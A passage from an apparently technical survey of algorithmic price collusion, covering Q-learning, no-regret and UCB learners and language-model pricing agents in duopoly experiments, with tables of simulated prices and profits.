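With instant reactions and full commitment, the fast seller's best rule is to charge 1.93 if the rival charges 2.15, and otherwise to charge (2 + q)/3. The rival earns 0.762 whether it charges 2.15 or ignores that target and charges 1.14, so it accepts the target. The fast seller earns 1.21, more than its share of the monopoly profit. Customers are worse off than they would be if both sellers charged the monopoly price.

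The fast seller needs the commitment to keep itself from undercutting its rival. Once the rival has set a price of 2.15, the fast seller would earn 1.44 by dropping its own price to 1.38, and a rival that expected this would never charge 2.15. A fast seller that cannot commit produces only the much smaller increases of the 2023 model.

Unlike the pure speed effect, coercion rests on a threat, but only one seller makes it. Its rival never punishes anyone and doesn't need to look ahead. Prices are still close to the monopoly level, even though two of the monopoly theorem's premises, fast reactions and rules that stay fixed, hold for only one seller.

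Prices can be high even when the rival has no information about a competitor. Brown and MacKay also consider a rival that sees only its own price and profit, and keeps moving its price in whichever direction raised profit last time. Two sellers that learn this way at equal speed reach a price of 1.00. Against such a learner, a fast seller can use a simpler rule, charging a fixed percentage of the learner's price, about 92 per cent in this market. Whenever the learner tries a lower price, the fast seller lowers its own, so the learner wins few extra customers and learns not to cut its price. The learner's price settles at 1.73. In Brown and MacKay's simulations, learning rivals converged rapidly to the coerced outcome.

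### Regret and the no-regret guarantee

In Brown and MacKay's last example, one seller learns and the other exploits how the first one learns. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats*, by Eshwar Ram Arunachaleswaran and four co-authors, shows that prices can rise between two such sellers even if the exploiting seller never reacts to anything.

The learner in this result can be any algorithm with a *no-regret* guarantee. Regret compares what a seller earned with what the best single price would have earned against the same sequence of rival prices:

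regret after T periods = max over p of Σ π(p, qₜ) − Σ π(pₜ, qₜ)

Here pₜ and qₜ are the two sellers' prices in period t. If a learner earned 30 over 100 periods but would have earned 34 by charging 0.50 throughout, its regret is 4. An algorithm is no-regret if its regret per period shrinks to zero as T grows, whatever the rival does. Many standard learning methods have this property. It seems a natural safeguard against high prices, since a learner that keeps missing chances to profit by undercutting its rival builds up regret.

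Suppose one customer arrives each period, will pay up to 1, and buys from the cheaper seller. Neither seller has costs, so the competitive price is close to zero and the monopoly price is 1. One seller uses a no-regret learner. The other, the *optimiser*, draws its price at random between 0 and 1 every period and ignores the learner.

1. If the learner charges x, it makes the sale with probability 1 − x and earns x(1 − x) on average. This is highest at x = 0.50, where it earns 0.25.
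2. The learner must therefore end up charging about 0.50 in nearly every period, because any other habit would build up regret.
3. The optimiser makes the sale whenever its random price is below 0.50, which earns it 0.125 on average.
4. The customer pays 0.375 on average, in a market where competition should drive the price almost to zero.

The learner has no reason to go lower, because the optimiser's high prices leave it plenty of profitable sales at 0.50. The optimiser can do better still by choosing its random prices more carefully. In the best version, it charges the full price of 1 in 37 per cent of periods and spreads its other prices between 0.37 and 1 so that the learner faces these options:

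| Learner's price | Chance that the optimiser charges more | Learner's average profit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.37 | 100% | 0.37 |
| 0.50 | 74% | 0.37 |
| 0.75 | 49% | 0.37 |
| Just below 1 | 37% | 0.37 |

The learner earns the same at each of these prices, so if the optimiser charges 1 very slightly more often, the learner's best price is just below 1. The learner then serves 37 per cent of customers at that price, and the optimiser serves the rest at an average of 0.58, so each earns about 0.37. Customers pay 0.74 on average. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues computed essentially the same figures for markets with up to 200 possible prices.

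The theorem also applies when the optimiser doesn't choose its best strategy. If the optimiser earns at least what it would by pricing uniformly at random, both sellers get a fixed share of the monopoly revenue, however fine the price grid. The learner benefits because an optimiser that earns this much must often charge high prices, which the learner could have undercut. The learner's no-regret guarantee ensures that it earns at least as much as it would have by undercutting them. A similar theorem holds for smoother demand if customers are sensitive enough to price differences.

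However, the proof guarantees the optimiser only a share of the monopoly revenue below 1 per cent, and the description "near-monopoly" depends on the computed figure of 0.74.

### Why neither seller would switch algorithms

An optimiser can keep a learner's price just below 1 indefinitely by playing a fixed mixture of high and low prices. If it instead undercut the learner slightly in every period, it would take the whole market for a while, but the learner would soon start undercutting in turn.

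The pair is in equilibrium only if no other algorithm would do better against the learner. Some no-regret algorithms don't meet this condition. *No Coin Left Behind* (2026) recounts a result by Deng, Schneider and Sivan that an opponent can earn more against *mean-based* learners than any fixed mixture of prices would yield. Mean-based learners almost never charge a price that would have earned clearly less than another against the rival's average past behaviour, so an opponent can train them on one pattern and then switch.

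A stronger guarantee, *no swap regret*, removes this opportunity. A learner with this guarantee also could not have gained by replacing one of its prices with another every time it charged it, such as charging 0.80 whenever it charged 0.90. Deng, Schneider and Sivan proved that an opponent can do essentially no better against such a learner than to repeat one fixed mixture of prices. The learner can do no better against a fixed mixture than to charge its best price. When one seller uses such a learner and the other repeats its best fixed mixture, neither can therefore gain more than a vanishing amount per period by switching to any other algorithm, including one that uses threats.

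This equilibrium is a counterexample to the view, held by many economists including Calvano and colleagues, that high prices come either from reward and punishment or from a failure to optimise. Both sellers optimise, and the optimiser's prices cannot depend on anything its rival does. The learner's expected reaction does deter the optimiser from constantly undercutting, but the learner has no strategy for keeping prices high. It lowers its price when doing so is profitable, just as a competitive seller would.

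### Two learners

If both sellers use the same kind of learner, prices usually fall to the competitive level. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues proved this for two mean-based no-regret learners in the market with one customer per period. Their bound on the time this takes is too large to be useful in practice, at more than 10⁷⁸ periods for 20 possible prices, but simulations converge far sooner. Hartline, Long and Zhang had earlier shown that two no-swap-regret learners also reach competitive prices, as had Chassang and Ortner.

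The plain no-regret guarantee is not enough by itself to prevent high prices. Suppose both sellers always charge the same price as each other, drawn from the optimiser's mixture in the table. The average price is 0.74, and since they split the sales, each earns 0.37. The best fixed price would also have earned 0.37, so neither seller has regret. Both do have swap regret, because whenever a seller charges 0.90, its rival does too, and charging 0.89 on those occasions would nearly double its profit.

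*Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* (2026) considers a market in which the monopoly price is unlimited. It proves that for any price above the competitive level, two sellers can satisfy the no-regret condition while both always charge at least that much. In the paper's simulations, however, regret-minimising agents reliably reached the competitive price. High prices without regret require the two sellers' prices to move together, and ordinary no-regret learners have no obvious way to coordinate them.

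### Experiments that move together

Some learners fall into step without arranging anything. Hansen, Misra and Pai (2021), in *Supra-Competitive Prices via Independent Algorithms*, simulated two sellers that each run price experiments as if they had no competitor. Neither uses any information about the other's price. Each seller uses an *upper confidence bound* (UCB) algorithm, a standard method for choosing among options with unknown payoffs. In its basic form, the algorithm gives every price a score,

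average profit at that price so far + √(2 ln t / n),

where t is the current period and n is the number of times the seller has tried the price. It then charges the price with the highest score. The second term favours prices that it has rarely tried.

Suppose there are only two prices, the logit duopoly's 1.47 and 1.93, and no random variation in demand. Each seller tries both prices in the first two periods. If they try them in the same order, both record a profit of 0.223 at the low price and 0.337 at the high one. Identical records produce identical scores, so they make the same choice in every later period and never observe the profits when only one of them charges the low price. If they try the prices in opposite orders, their records are still identical after two periods, and they move together from the third. Hansen and colleagues proved that in both cases the share of periods spent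 at the low price shrinks to zero.

With more prices and some noise, the same thing happens less perfectly. In the main simulations, a seller's demand was 0.48 − 0.9p + 0.6q, with a competitive price of 0.40 and a monopoly price of 0.80. Each pair of sellers ran for two million periods, with the following results:

| Signal relative to noise | Median final price | Runs with prices less than 1 cent apart | Profit earned, as a share of the best possible against the rival's prices |
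|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.47 | 3% | 95% |
| 1 | 0.64 | 25% | 89% |
| 2.5 | 0.70 | 54% | 83% |
| 10 | 0.75 | 69% | 81% |

Hansen and colleagues show in their appendix why sellers that change their prices together end up charging more. If its rival's price stays fixed, a seller loses 0.9 sales for each unit it adds to its own price. If the rival always makes the same change, the seller loses only 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3. A seller that doesn't know about the rival assumes its customers are this insensitive to price and calculates its best price as 0.48/(2 × 0.3) = 0.80, which is the monopoly price. When the two sellers' price experiments are unrelated, the same calculation gives 0.40.

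Noise makes the sellers' pricing less synchronised because each seller gets different random results, and deliberate randomness has the same effect. When both sellers used an algorithm that chose a random price 1 per cent of the time and otherwise the price with the best record, the median price stayed at 0.41 or 0.42 at every noise level.

The last column of the table shows that, at the highest prices, each seller could have earned considerably more by pricing differently against its rival, which distinguishes this case from collusion. Banchio and Mantegazza described a closely related mechanism, the spontaneous coupling of Q-learning agents.

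A seller can misread demand in this way without using UCB. Hansen and colleagues discuss earlier work by Cooper, Homem-de-Mello and Kleywegt, whose sellers repeatedly fit a straight line to their own sales and prices. If the sellers know how strongly demand responds to their price and estimate only the overall level of demand, they reach the competitive price. If they know the level and estimate the response, they reach the monopoly price. If they estimate both, the result depends on where they start. *Conjectural Variations in Competitive Dynamic Pricing* (2026) also finds that correlated experiments that leave out rivals' prices can move a market away from the competitive equilibrium.

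Hansen and colleagues looked for signs of the effect in prices for 830 best-selling Amazon products. The top two sellers' prices tended to be either nearly unrelated or almost perfectly correlated. For products with steadier demand, their prices were more correlated, as the theory predicts, and higher relative to other sellers' prices. This pattern is only suggestive, because Hansen and colleagues could not observe costs or the sellers' algorithms and had to infer how steady demand was from the flow of customer reviews.

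### Lambin's challenge to Calvano

In *Less than meets the eye*, Xavier Lambin (2024) applies a similar idea to Q-learning. He argues that simultaneous experimentation explains the high prices that Calvano and colleagues attributed to reward and punishment. Each agent forms its first estimates while its rival is also experimenting, so those estimates reflect a rival that charges many different prices. Q-learning corrects old estimates slowly. If both agents reduce their exploration at the same time, they may settle on high prices before either learns that undercutting is profitable.

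Lambin replicated the experiment and found supracompetitive prices even for agents with no memory, contrary to what Calvano and colleagues reported. Lambin regards the apparent punishments as a by-product of slow learning, not as the cause of the high prices. Unlike spontaneous coupling, this account can explain prices that settle at a constant level, as they did in most of Calvano's sessions.

*Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (2026) describes work showing that a rival can respond to a price cut, prices can recover and the cut can be unprofitable even when the agents' strategies are neither an equilibrium nor a reward-punishment scheme. Observing this pattern after one kind of cut is therefore not conclusive evidence of either.

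Lambin's explanation is more persuasive about how prices become high than about why they stay high. Calvano's trained agents gave up very little of the available profit. If the high prices were purely an error, as in Hansen's simulations, a perfectly informed agent should have gained much more. Agents experimenting at the same time may have pushed prices up early in training, then learned responses that made undercutting unprofitable.

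### Methods that reach the competitive price

Many learning methods never coordinate on high prices. In *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition*, Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner (2026) proved that mean-based learners converge to the competitive price or one next to it. The proof covers identical sellers when demand is linear, logit, or goes entirely to the seller with the lowest price. It applies to Exp3, a widely used method that chooses prices at random but favours those with better results, and that requires data only on the seller's own profit.

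They also tested several methods that sellers might plausibly use. Sustained high prices appeared only when there were few sellers and all of them used the same version of UCB or Q-learning. Pairing UCB with a different algorithm brought prices down quickly, as one would expect if high prices depend on sellers running identical experiments.

Evidence on more elaborate methods is mixed. In *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026), proximal policy optimisation moved towards the competitive price for both identical and differentiated products, but in Frick's simulations it produced very high prices. An algorithm's name is therefore a poor guide to the price it will produce. Its behaviour against a copy of itself is also a poor guide, because two mean-based learners compete with each other, yet either would help to keep prices high against an optimiser.

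### Identifying the monopoly theorem's mechanism

A high price among learned agents therefore does not by itself show that the monopoly theorem's mechanism is at work. Even the usual test for collusion, a forced price cut, can mislead, because a rival may react and make the cut unprofitable without any collusion. Brown and MacKay's two sellers are not colluding, but if the slow one is forced to cut its price from 1.14 to 1.00, the fast one responds by cutting its own from 1.05 to 1.00, and the slow seller's profit falls from 0.762 to 0.750.

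The size of the reaction is more informative. When its rival cuts its price, the fast seller lowers its own by only a third as much, which is its most profitable reply. Calvano's trained agents responded to a small cut by pricing well below the rival's new price, which suggests punishment. Tit-for-tat, the rule behind the monopoly theorem, would match the cut exactly and match a price rise just as quickly. An experimenter can therefore look for the theorem's mechanism by forcing a price up as well as down, and checking whether the seller that raises its price does so because it expects its rival to follow.

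## Language-model agents that set prices each period

The learning agents described so far start with no information about pricing, but a large language model starts with a good deal, because its developer first trains it to predict text from a vast collection that includes business writing and economics. The developer then trains it further to give answers that people find helpful. A seller can use such a model to set prices by writing instructions in ordinary English, without training it on the market in question.

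### How the agent works

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, designed the experiment that later studies have mostly adapted. Two sellers compete in the logit duopoly for 300 periods, and a language model sets each seller's price. In every period, each model receives a new message with five parts:

1. general instructions, with long-run profit as the top priority
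2. the unit cost and a warning against prices above a certain ceiling
3. a table of the last 100 periods, with both sellers' prices and the seller's own sales and profit
4. the notes that the agent wrote in the previous period
5. a request to explain its reasoning, write new notes and name a price

The model retains nothing between messages, so a plan carries over only if it is in the notes. The message omits the demand formula and the fact that the rival is also a program. The agents see each other's prices but have no other contact.

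A Q-learning agent learns by changing the numbers in its table. The model in a language-model agent stays fixed during the experiment, and only its input text changes. It can also use information from its training, such as that a lower price usually sells more. If prices were set hourly, each of Fish and colleagues' runs would take less than two weeks, while Calvano and colleagues' agents would take 97 years to settle. The shorter time removes the objection that no firm would wait for its software to learn, but it does not explain why the prices are high.

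### Two prompts and their prices

Fish and colleagues first tested several models as monopolists, on the grounds that a model that cannot price well alone is no use in a competitive market. GPT-4 did best, so they used it for the main experiment, which they ran in December 2023 and January 2024. They compared two sets of instructions that differ only in a few lines:

- The *cautious prompt* asks the agent to explore many strategies but says it "should not take actions which undermine profitability".
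- The *aggressive prompt* asks it to explore "possibly risky or aggressive options for data-gathering purposes". It adds that undercutting the competitor usually sells more, and that the agent should commit to a strategy only once it is confident that no other earns more.

Neither prompt mentions collusion, retaliation or price wars. Each pair of agents used the same prompt, and Fish and colleagues ran 21 markets with each. They also varied the currency scale, in case the model treated a price of 1.50 differently from one of 15.00. The table gives results for the last 50 periods, converted to the units used earlier, in which the competitive price of 1.47 earns each seller 0.223 and the monopoly price of 1.93 earns 0.337:

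| Prompt and model | Average price | Average profit per seller | Collusion index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious, GPT-4 | Well above the aggressive prompt's, and in some runs above 1.93 | Close to 0.337 | Close to 1 |
| Aggressive, GPT-4 | 1.69 | 0.286 | 0.55 |
| Cautious, GPT-5.2 | 1.79 | 0.272 | 0.43 |

Both prompts produced supracompetitive prices, and the cautious one brought the sellers close to monopoly profit. When Fish and colleagues asked agents with the cautious prompt whether pricing below the competitor sells more, the agents consistently said yes. The difference therefore isn't explained by the aggressive prompt's remark about undercutting adding a fact that the cautious agents lacked.

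The last row comes from a repeat in February 2026 with GPT-5.2, a much more capable model, set to high reasoning effort. Its average price was higher than that of GPT-4 with the aggressive prompt, but its average profit was lower. Two sellers who both charged the average price of 1.79 would each earn 0.325, so either the two prices often differed or some runs ended far from the average. The median profit was 0.292, which gives an index of 0.60. Prices therefore remained high after two years of progress in the models, but they were less uniform.

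Other models vary far more. *Faithful yet Collusive* (2026) compared nine model families in a duopoly, using an index on which 0 is competitive and 1 is monopoly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.98 over two prompts and GPT-5 averaged 0.56. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.72 with one prompt and 0.02 with the other. All the open-source models scored below −0.4, and the lowest, Llama-3.1 8B, scored −2.2. These negative scores mean that the models mistakenly priced below the competitive level.

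### Rewards and punishments in the price record

To find out whether the agents respond to each other, Fish and colleagues fitted this equation to prices from period 101 onwards:

own price now = constant + γ × own last price + δ × rival's last price + error

Here δ measures the response to the rival and is not a discount factor. The constant differs between sellers and runs, so the estimates do not simply reflect higher prices in some markets than in others.

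| Estimate | Cautious prompt | Aggressive prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Own last price (γ) | 0.484 | 0.280 |
| Rival's last price (δ) | 0.103 | 0.022 |

With the cautious prompt, a seller whose rival cut its price by 0.10 charged about 0.01 less in the next period. Because γ is positive, part of that reduction carried over into later periods. Fish and colleagues say the pattern is consistent with a reward-punishment scheme, and note that the prompt that led to higher prices also led to stronger and longer-lasting responses. The evidence for any response under the aggressive prompt is weak, since the estimate is significant only at the 10 per cent level.

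The responses are too small to sustain the monopoly price by themselves. Suppose a seller permanently cuts its price from 1.93 to 1.66, and its rival responds in line with the cautious-prompt estimates. The rival's price eventually falls by 0.103/(1 − 0.484), or 0.20, for each unit of the cut, and so only to about 1.87. The first seller would then earn about 0.39 a period instead of 0.337. In Calvano and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, the rival responded to the same cut by immediately lowering its price to about 1.58.

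A positive δ doesn't require punishment. In this market, a seller that simply chose its most profitable reply would lower its price by about 0.4 for each unit its rival's price fell, which is more than these agents did. The regression doesn't rule out a harsher response to a large cut, because it averages over ordinary price movements, most of which may be small. But it also can't establish how the agents would have responded to a forced cut, because nobody forced one in these markets.

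### Planting thoughts about price wars

Fish and colleagues also looked at the agents' notes. Of the 88,419 sentences in their plans, 239 mentioned a price war. About 60 per cent of these came from agents with the cautious prompt, and nearly all were closer in meaning to "avoid a price war" than to "start a price war" by a standard measure of text similarity.

The reasons a model gives need not be the cause of its price. It might settle on a price in some other way and then write a plausible explanation. Fish and colleagues therefore devised a test they call *implantation*, which works because an experimenter can return a simulated market to any earlier moment:

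1. Take a finished run and reset it to the start of one of periods 2 to 13.
2. Replace one agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars, taken from another agent's notes, and erase the rest of its notes.
3. Let the agent set its price, and compare it with the price it set in the original run.

They did this with three such sentences, for both agents in all 42 runs, and prices rose by 0.039 on average. They repeated the test with four sentences that recommended undercutting, and prices fell by 0.038. The fall was 0.050 in runs with the cautious prompt and 0.025 in runs with the aggressive prompt, where the agents were probably already inclined to undercut.

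Both tests erased the agent's earlier notes, so the loss of those notes can't explain why prices moved in opposite directions. This is good evidence that what an agent writes about price wars affects the prices it sets. The effect on a single price is small, about 4 per cent of the monopoly markup, but it could add up if repeated every period.

The test doesn't establish that fear of price wars is the main reason for high prices. Fewer than 3 in 1,000 sentences mentioned price wars, and the test covers only the first few periods of a run, before prices had settled. It also doesn't establish whether the fear is justified. An agent could avoid undercutting because it believes its rival would retaliate, even if the rival would hardly react.

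### What the agent is allowed to see

*How language model agents reshape price competition* (October 2026) examines how much it matters how a seller sets up its agent. Most runs use Gemini 3 Flash. In one version, which follows Fish and colleagues closely, the agent sets a price every period after reading the full record of the last 100 periods, including the rival's prices. In the other, the agent decides only every 25 or 50 periods. It reads a summary of how each of its own prices has performed, with no information about the rival's prices, and assigns a probability to each of 21 possible prices. The program then draws prices from those probabilities until the next decision.

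In one market, both sellers offer an identical product and the cheaper one serves everyone. Each unit costs the sellers 0.10, and customers will pay up to 0.36. When the agents saw the full record, customers received only 15 per cent of the gains from trade, which corresponds to an average price of about 0.32. When the agents saw the summary instead, customers received 95 per cent, and the price was close to 0.11.

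To find out which difference mattered, the researchers returned to the logit duopoly and changed one feature at a time, with five runs for each version. The index in this table is based on prices instead of profits. The last column shows how often the agents' notes discussed the rival, for example by mentioning retaliation, price wars or undercutting:

| Version of the agent | Price index | Notes that discuss the rival |
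|---|---|---|
| Full record, rival's price visible | About 1 | 96 to 99% |
| Same, but replies with probabilities | About 1 | 96 to 99% |
| Full record, rival's price hidden | About half as high | 45% |
| Summary, rival's price visible | About half as high | 82% |
| Summary, rival's price hidden | Lower still | 3 to 6% |
| Summary, rival's price hidden, probabilities every 50 periods | 0.13 | Not measured in the same way |

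Prices depended on the information the agents received but not on the form of their reply. The size of the effect is uncertain because individual runs with less information varied widely. A shorter record did not lower prices, so the agents apparently need to see the rival's recent prices in order but don't need many of them. The researchers used a list of key words to count what the notes discuss, and this method was right in 58 of the 66 cases they checked by hand.

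The researchers also imitated the summary version with a simple search rule that has no model of the rival. The rule keeps most of its previous probabilities, shifts some weight towards prices that recently earned well, and tries only slightly higher prices than the one it has been using most. When it took the agent's place in simulated markets, it came within 0.020 of the agent's final price on average, while the alternatives they tried missed by between 0.033 and 0.074. The rule does not reproduce the high-price version. Agents that see the full record often decline to make a profitable cut, writing that it would lead the rival to lower its prices later.

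### Two sellers who consult the same model

Competing sellers may well use the same model, since a few companies supply most of the market. Cao and Hu (2026), in *LLM Collusion*, show how this could raise prices without retaliation or even a record of past prices. Their two sellers can each charge a high or a low price, and they follow whatever the model recommends. A number r between 1 and 2 measures how profitable high prices are. The table gives profits in general and for r = 1.5, with seller 1's profit first:

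| Seller 1, seller 2 | Profits | With r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| High, high | 2r, 2r | 3, 3 |
| High, low | r, 2 + r | 1.5, 3.5 |
| Low, high | 2 + r, r | 3.5, 1.5 |
| Low, low | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |

The low price earns more whatever the rival charges, so two independent sellers would both choose it. In each round, however, the shared model leans towards the high price with probability θ and towards the low price otherwise. Each seller then receives a recommendation that matches this leaning with probability ρ, which Cao and Hu call *output fidelity*. The two recommendations can differ, but they agree more often as ρ rises.

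From time to time, the model's developer retrains it on the results. If sellers who received the high recommendation earned more on average than those who received the low one, θ rises. If they earned less, it falls. With r = 1.5 and θ starting at one half, the comparison depends on ρ as follows:

| Output fidelity (ρ) | Average profit after "high" | Average profit after "low" | Effect on θ |
|---|---|---|---|
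| 0.70 | 2.37 | 2.63 | Falls |
| 0.85 | 2.62 | 2.38 | Rises |

At 0.85, a seller told to charge the high price usually has a rival that received the same advice, so both earn 3. At 0.70, the rival too often receives the opposite advice and takes most of the profit. Cao and Hu prove that high prices can last only if

ρ > ½ × [1 + √((2 − r)/r)],

or about 0.789 when r is 1.5. Below this threshold, θ always falls towards zero. Above it, the result depends on where θ starts. With ρ = 0.85, a model that starts with θ above 0.154 moves towards 0.846, if each retraining uses enough data. Both sellers then charge the high price in about 61 per cent of rounds. A model that starts below 0.154 ends up leaning towards the low price every time. If ρ is exactly 1, the two recommendations never differ, and θ rises to 1 from any starting point between 0 and 1.

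Firms that want consistent answers usually set a model's *temperature*, which controls how random its output is, close to zero. This raises ρ. Infrequent retraining also makes high prices more likely, because a small batch of results is noisy and may push θ below the lower threshold by chance. In simulations that started at one half with ρ = 0.85, 15 per cent of runs ended with high prices when the developer retrained the model after every round, 70 per cent when it did so after every 4 rounds, and 100 per cent when it did so after every 64.

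These high prices are not an equilibrium between the sellers. Once θ settles at 0.846, each seller earns about 2.74 a round, but a seller that ignored the advice and always charged the low price would earn about 3.11 if its rival kept following it. The retraining does not detect this gain because it compares sellers who received different advice, even though a seller's advice also indicates what its rival was probably told. Hansen and colleagues' sellers made a similar error when their price experiments moved together. Cao and Hu assume that sellers follow recommendations, and treat any seller that sometimes overrides them as having a lower ρ.

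Cao and Hu's model, as it stands, also can't account for Fish and colleagues' results. Fish and colleagues' messages were excluded from the language models' training data, so no retraining took place, and their agents were given a record of past prices, which Cao and Hu leave out. The shared leaning could carry over, because two copies of one language model, given similar tables and the same instructions, may tend towards similar prices from the start.

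### The monopoly theorem's premises

Lamba and Zhuk's theorem doesn't explain these prices either, although the experiments meet some of its conditions. The two sellers are usually identical by design. No owner changes the agent's policy during a run, so it stays fixed in the sense that the same model with the same prompt will give the same range of answers to the same message.

However, the rule that stays fixed is one that turns a long message into a price. The theorem requires a rule that turns the rival's current price into a reply, so that a seller can raise its price knowing that its rival will match it. A language-model agent may answer the same rival price differently in periods 50 and 200 because its notes and table have changed. These agents also react as slowly as those in the Q-learning experiments.

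The agent must infer its rival's policy from prices, and it can sometimes do this very quickly. In one run in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, the rival followed a simple rule, raising its price one step after a sale and lowering it one step after a period without sales. The agent matched the rival's price from period 3 onwards, and since a tie counted as a sale, both prices rose together and reached the highest possible price by period 21. This is close to what a seller in the theorem does when it meets tit-for-tat. But this is a single run against a very predictable rival, and another language model's policy would be much harder to infer.

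These experiments do not show exact, forward-looking optimisation. Some agents with the cautious prompt charged more than the monopoly price, where both sellers would earn more by charging less. The open-source models in *Faithful yet Collusive* charged less than the monopoly price.

The agents also violate the theorem's last premise, that sellers ignore history that no longer affects profits. In the logit duopoly, a rival's past prices no longer affect profits, yet hiding them from the agents roughly halved the price index. The agents' high prices therefore depend heavily on information that the theorem assumes sellers ignore.

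### Equilibrium or advice

Language-model agents might charge high prices because they have inferred that undercutting their particular rival would be unprofitable, or because they are repeating advice from business books and articles, such as avoiding price wars and protecting margins. Fish and colleagues say it is an open question what in a model's training leads it to avoid price wars, and consider it plausible that published documents on antitrust play a part.

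The agents respond to changes in wording that don't affect anyone's profits, which favours the second explanation. Two prompts with the same goal produced quite different prices in the same market. Neves Bussmann (2026) ran a language-model duopoly in English and in Portuguese and found that the language influenced the outcome. Cao and Hu cite an experiment by Robinson and Burden in which models cooperated about 98 per cent of the time when a game was presented as a real business situation, but only 37 per cent of the time when the same rules were presented as an imaginary world.

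The agents could still be in equilibrium, because the folk theorem allows many equilibria in one market. A phrase in the prompt could lead both agents to expect the same one, as a shared custom does among people. The wording would then determine which equilibrium they reach, and neither agent would gain by departing from it alone.

Changes to the market itself are more informative, because an equilibrium should respond to them. Fish and colleagues tested one such change by adding a statement to the aggressive prompt that profit received sooner is always better than profit received later. Over 12 runs, the average price was still 1.69, and the agents' notes were 1.7 times as likely to discuss price wars. In theory, impatient sellers should find it harder to collude, but even perfectly rational sellers might not have changed their prices here, because the prompt gave no discount factor and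 a grim trigger can support the monopoly price in this market for any discount factor above about 0.4. Telling the agents to value next period's profit at a fifth of today's would be a better test.

The most direct evidence would come from forced price cuts like those in the Q-learning experiments, but the experimenter would also have to try other departures. *How language model agents reshape price competition* sets itself the standard that no alternative policy should earn a seller substantially more while its rival continues to respond as before. It has not yet run this test, so it describes its results as "price regimes" and does not claim they are equilibria. The test is easier with language models than with people because an experimenter can restart the same market from the same point as often as needed.

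Replacing the rival in the logit duopoly with a seller that always charges 1.93, whatever the agent does, would help to separate the two explanations further. The agent could then raise its profit permanently by cutting its price to 1.66. An agent that pays attention to its rival's behavior should try a cut, see that the rival doesn't respond, and keep its price low. One that only repeats advice about price wars would stay near 1.93, even after a hundred periods without a price war.

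## Choosing a pricing rule or agent instead of a price

A language-model agent that sets a new price every period can respond differently each time, but sellers in the monopoly theorem choose a pricing rule and must keep it until the next revision. *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes* (Hillenbrand, Normann and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with a similar choice of rules, first with people and then with language models.

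### Fifty periods under fixed rules

Two sellers offer an identical product that costs nothing to supply. In each period, one customer buys one unit from the cheaper seller, and a coin toss breaks ties. Prices are whole numbers from 2 to 10. Both sellers set a starting price for period 1, and a random draw decides which one sets a price next. From then on they take turns, as in Maskin and Tirole's model, so each price lasts two periods.

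Participants choose their rules on a dashboard modelled on commercial repricing tools. Besides a starting price, each picks one response for when it made the last sale and another for when it lost it. The options are the same in both cases:

- keep its current price
- charge a fixed price
- raise or lower its own last price by a set amount
- match the rival's last price, or go above or below it by a set amount

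Another setting determines what happens if the rule gives a price outside the permitted range. The program then plays all 50 periods at once. Afterwards, both participants see every price and both average profits, and each may change their rule before facing the same rival again. They play five such rounds.

The sellers' joint profit in each period equals the lower price. Each seller earns an average of 1 per period if both always charge the competitive price of 2, and 5 if both always charge the monopoly price of 10. The collusion index is therefore the average market price minus 2, divided by 8.

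Many dashboard settings produce identical behaviour. After removing the duplicates, Hillenbrand and colleagues were left with 67,068 distinct strategies. They calculated expected profits for all 4.5 billion pairings and looked for those in which neither seller could gain by switching to another strategy. These equilibria fall into three families:

| Outcome | Strategies | Pairings | Average profits |
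|---|---|---|---|
| Both always charge 2 | 395 | 156,025 | 1 each |
| Both always charge the same price, from 3 to 10 | 67 | 627 | Half the price each |
| Prices cycle, and one seller always restarts the cycle | 12 | 20 | 1.95 and 3.17, or 2.20 and 2.70 |

In the second family, a seller keeps its price after a sale and matches its rival's price after losing one. A seller that cuts its price gains only until its rival matches the cut, and neither seller's rule ever raises the price again. In the third family, the sellers undercut each other until one jumps back to a high price, and the other takes the larger share of the profit.

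Permanent competition is an equilibrium here because both participants commit at the same time. If the rival's rule is to charge 2 for all 50 periods, no other rule earns more than 1. The monopoly theorem excludes this outcome because its sellers revise one at a time and each anticipates the other's response.

### Tit-for-tat and undercutting, period by period

The table compares tit-for-tat with an undercutting rule that charges 1 less than the rival but never goes below 2. All the rules start at 10, and seller A moves first. Each cell gives A's price and then B's:

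| Period | Two tit-for-tat rules | Two undercutting rules | A undercuts, B uses tit-for-tat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10, 10 | 10, 10 | 10, 10 |
| 2 (A moves) | 10, 10 | 9, 10 | 9, 10 |
| 3 (B moves) | 10, 10 | 9, 8 | 9, 9 |
| 4 (A moves) | 10, 10 | 7, 8 | 8, 9 |
| 5 (B moves) | 10, 10 | 7, 6 | 8, 8 |
| Average market price over 50 periods | 10 | 2.72 | 3.28 |

Two undercutting rules reach a price of 2 in period 9 and stay there. If B uses tit-for-tat, an undercutting rival takes until period 16 to reach that price. The rival earns about 2.1 per period, when it would have earned 5 by matching B, and B earns only 1.2. Tit-for-tat therefore makes undercutting a mistake, but it can't keep the price up against a rival that undercuts anyway.

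Under tit-for-tat, the price also stays permanently at one of the two starting prices. If A starts at 10 and B at 6, that price is 6 when A moves first and 10 when B moves first.

### The rules people chose

Hillenbrand and colleagues ran the experiment online in December 2025 with 966 people in 483 pairs. All participants could build any of the rules, but some received help that resembled the advice and ready-made settings in commercial tools:

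| Help on the dashboard | Average market price | Collusion index | Rules of the tit-for-tat type |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.43 | 0.18 | 8.1% |
| Chatbot with neutral advice | 3.52 | 0.19 | 6.5% |
| Warning about price wars | 4.13 | 0.27 | 12.4% |
| The warning and a chatbot that repeats it | 4.15 | 0.27 | 6.5% |
| The warning and a menu of three ready-made rules | 4.26 | 0.28 | 23.3% |
| The warning and a one-click tit-for-tat rule starting at 10 | 5.28 | 0.41 | 40.0% |

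Every kind of help except the neutral chatbot raised prices significantly. Without help, about 35 per cent of the rules undercut the rival or steadily lowered the seller's own price, compared with 25 per cent with the warning alone. Starting prices mattered at least as much. Once Hillenbrand and colleagues controlled for the lower starting price in each pair, the differences between the groups were no longer significant.

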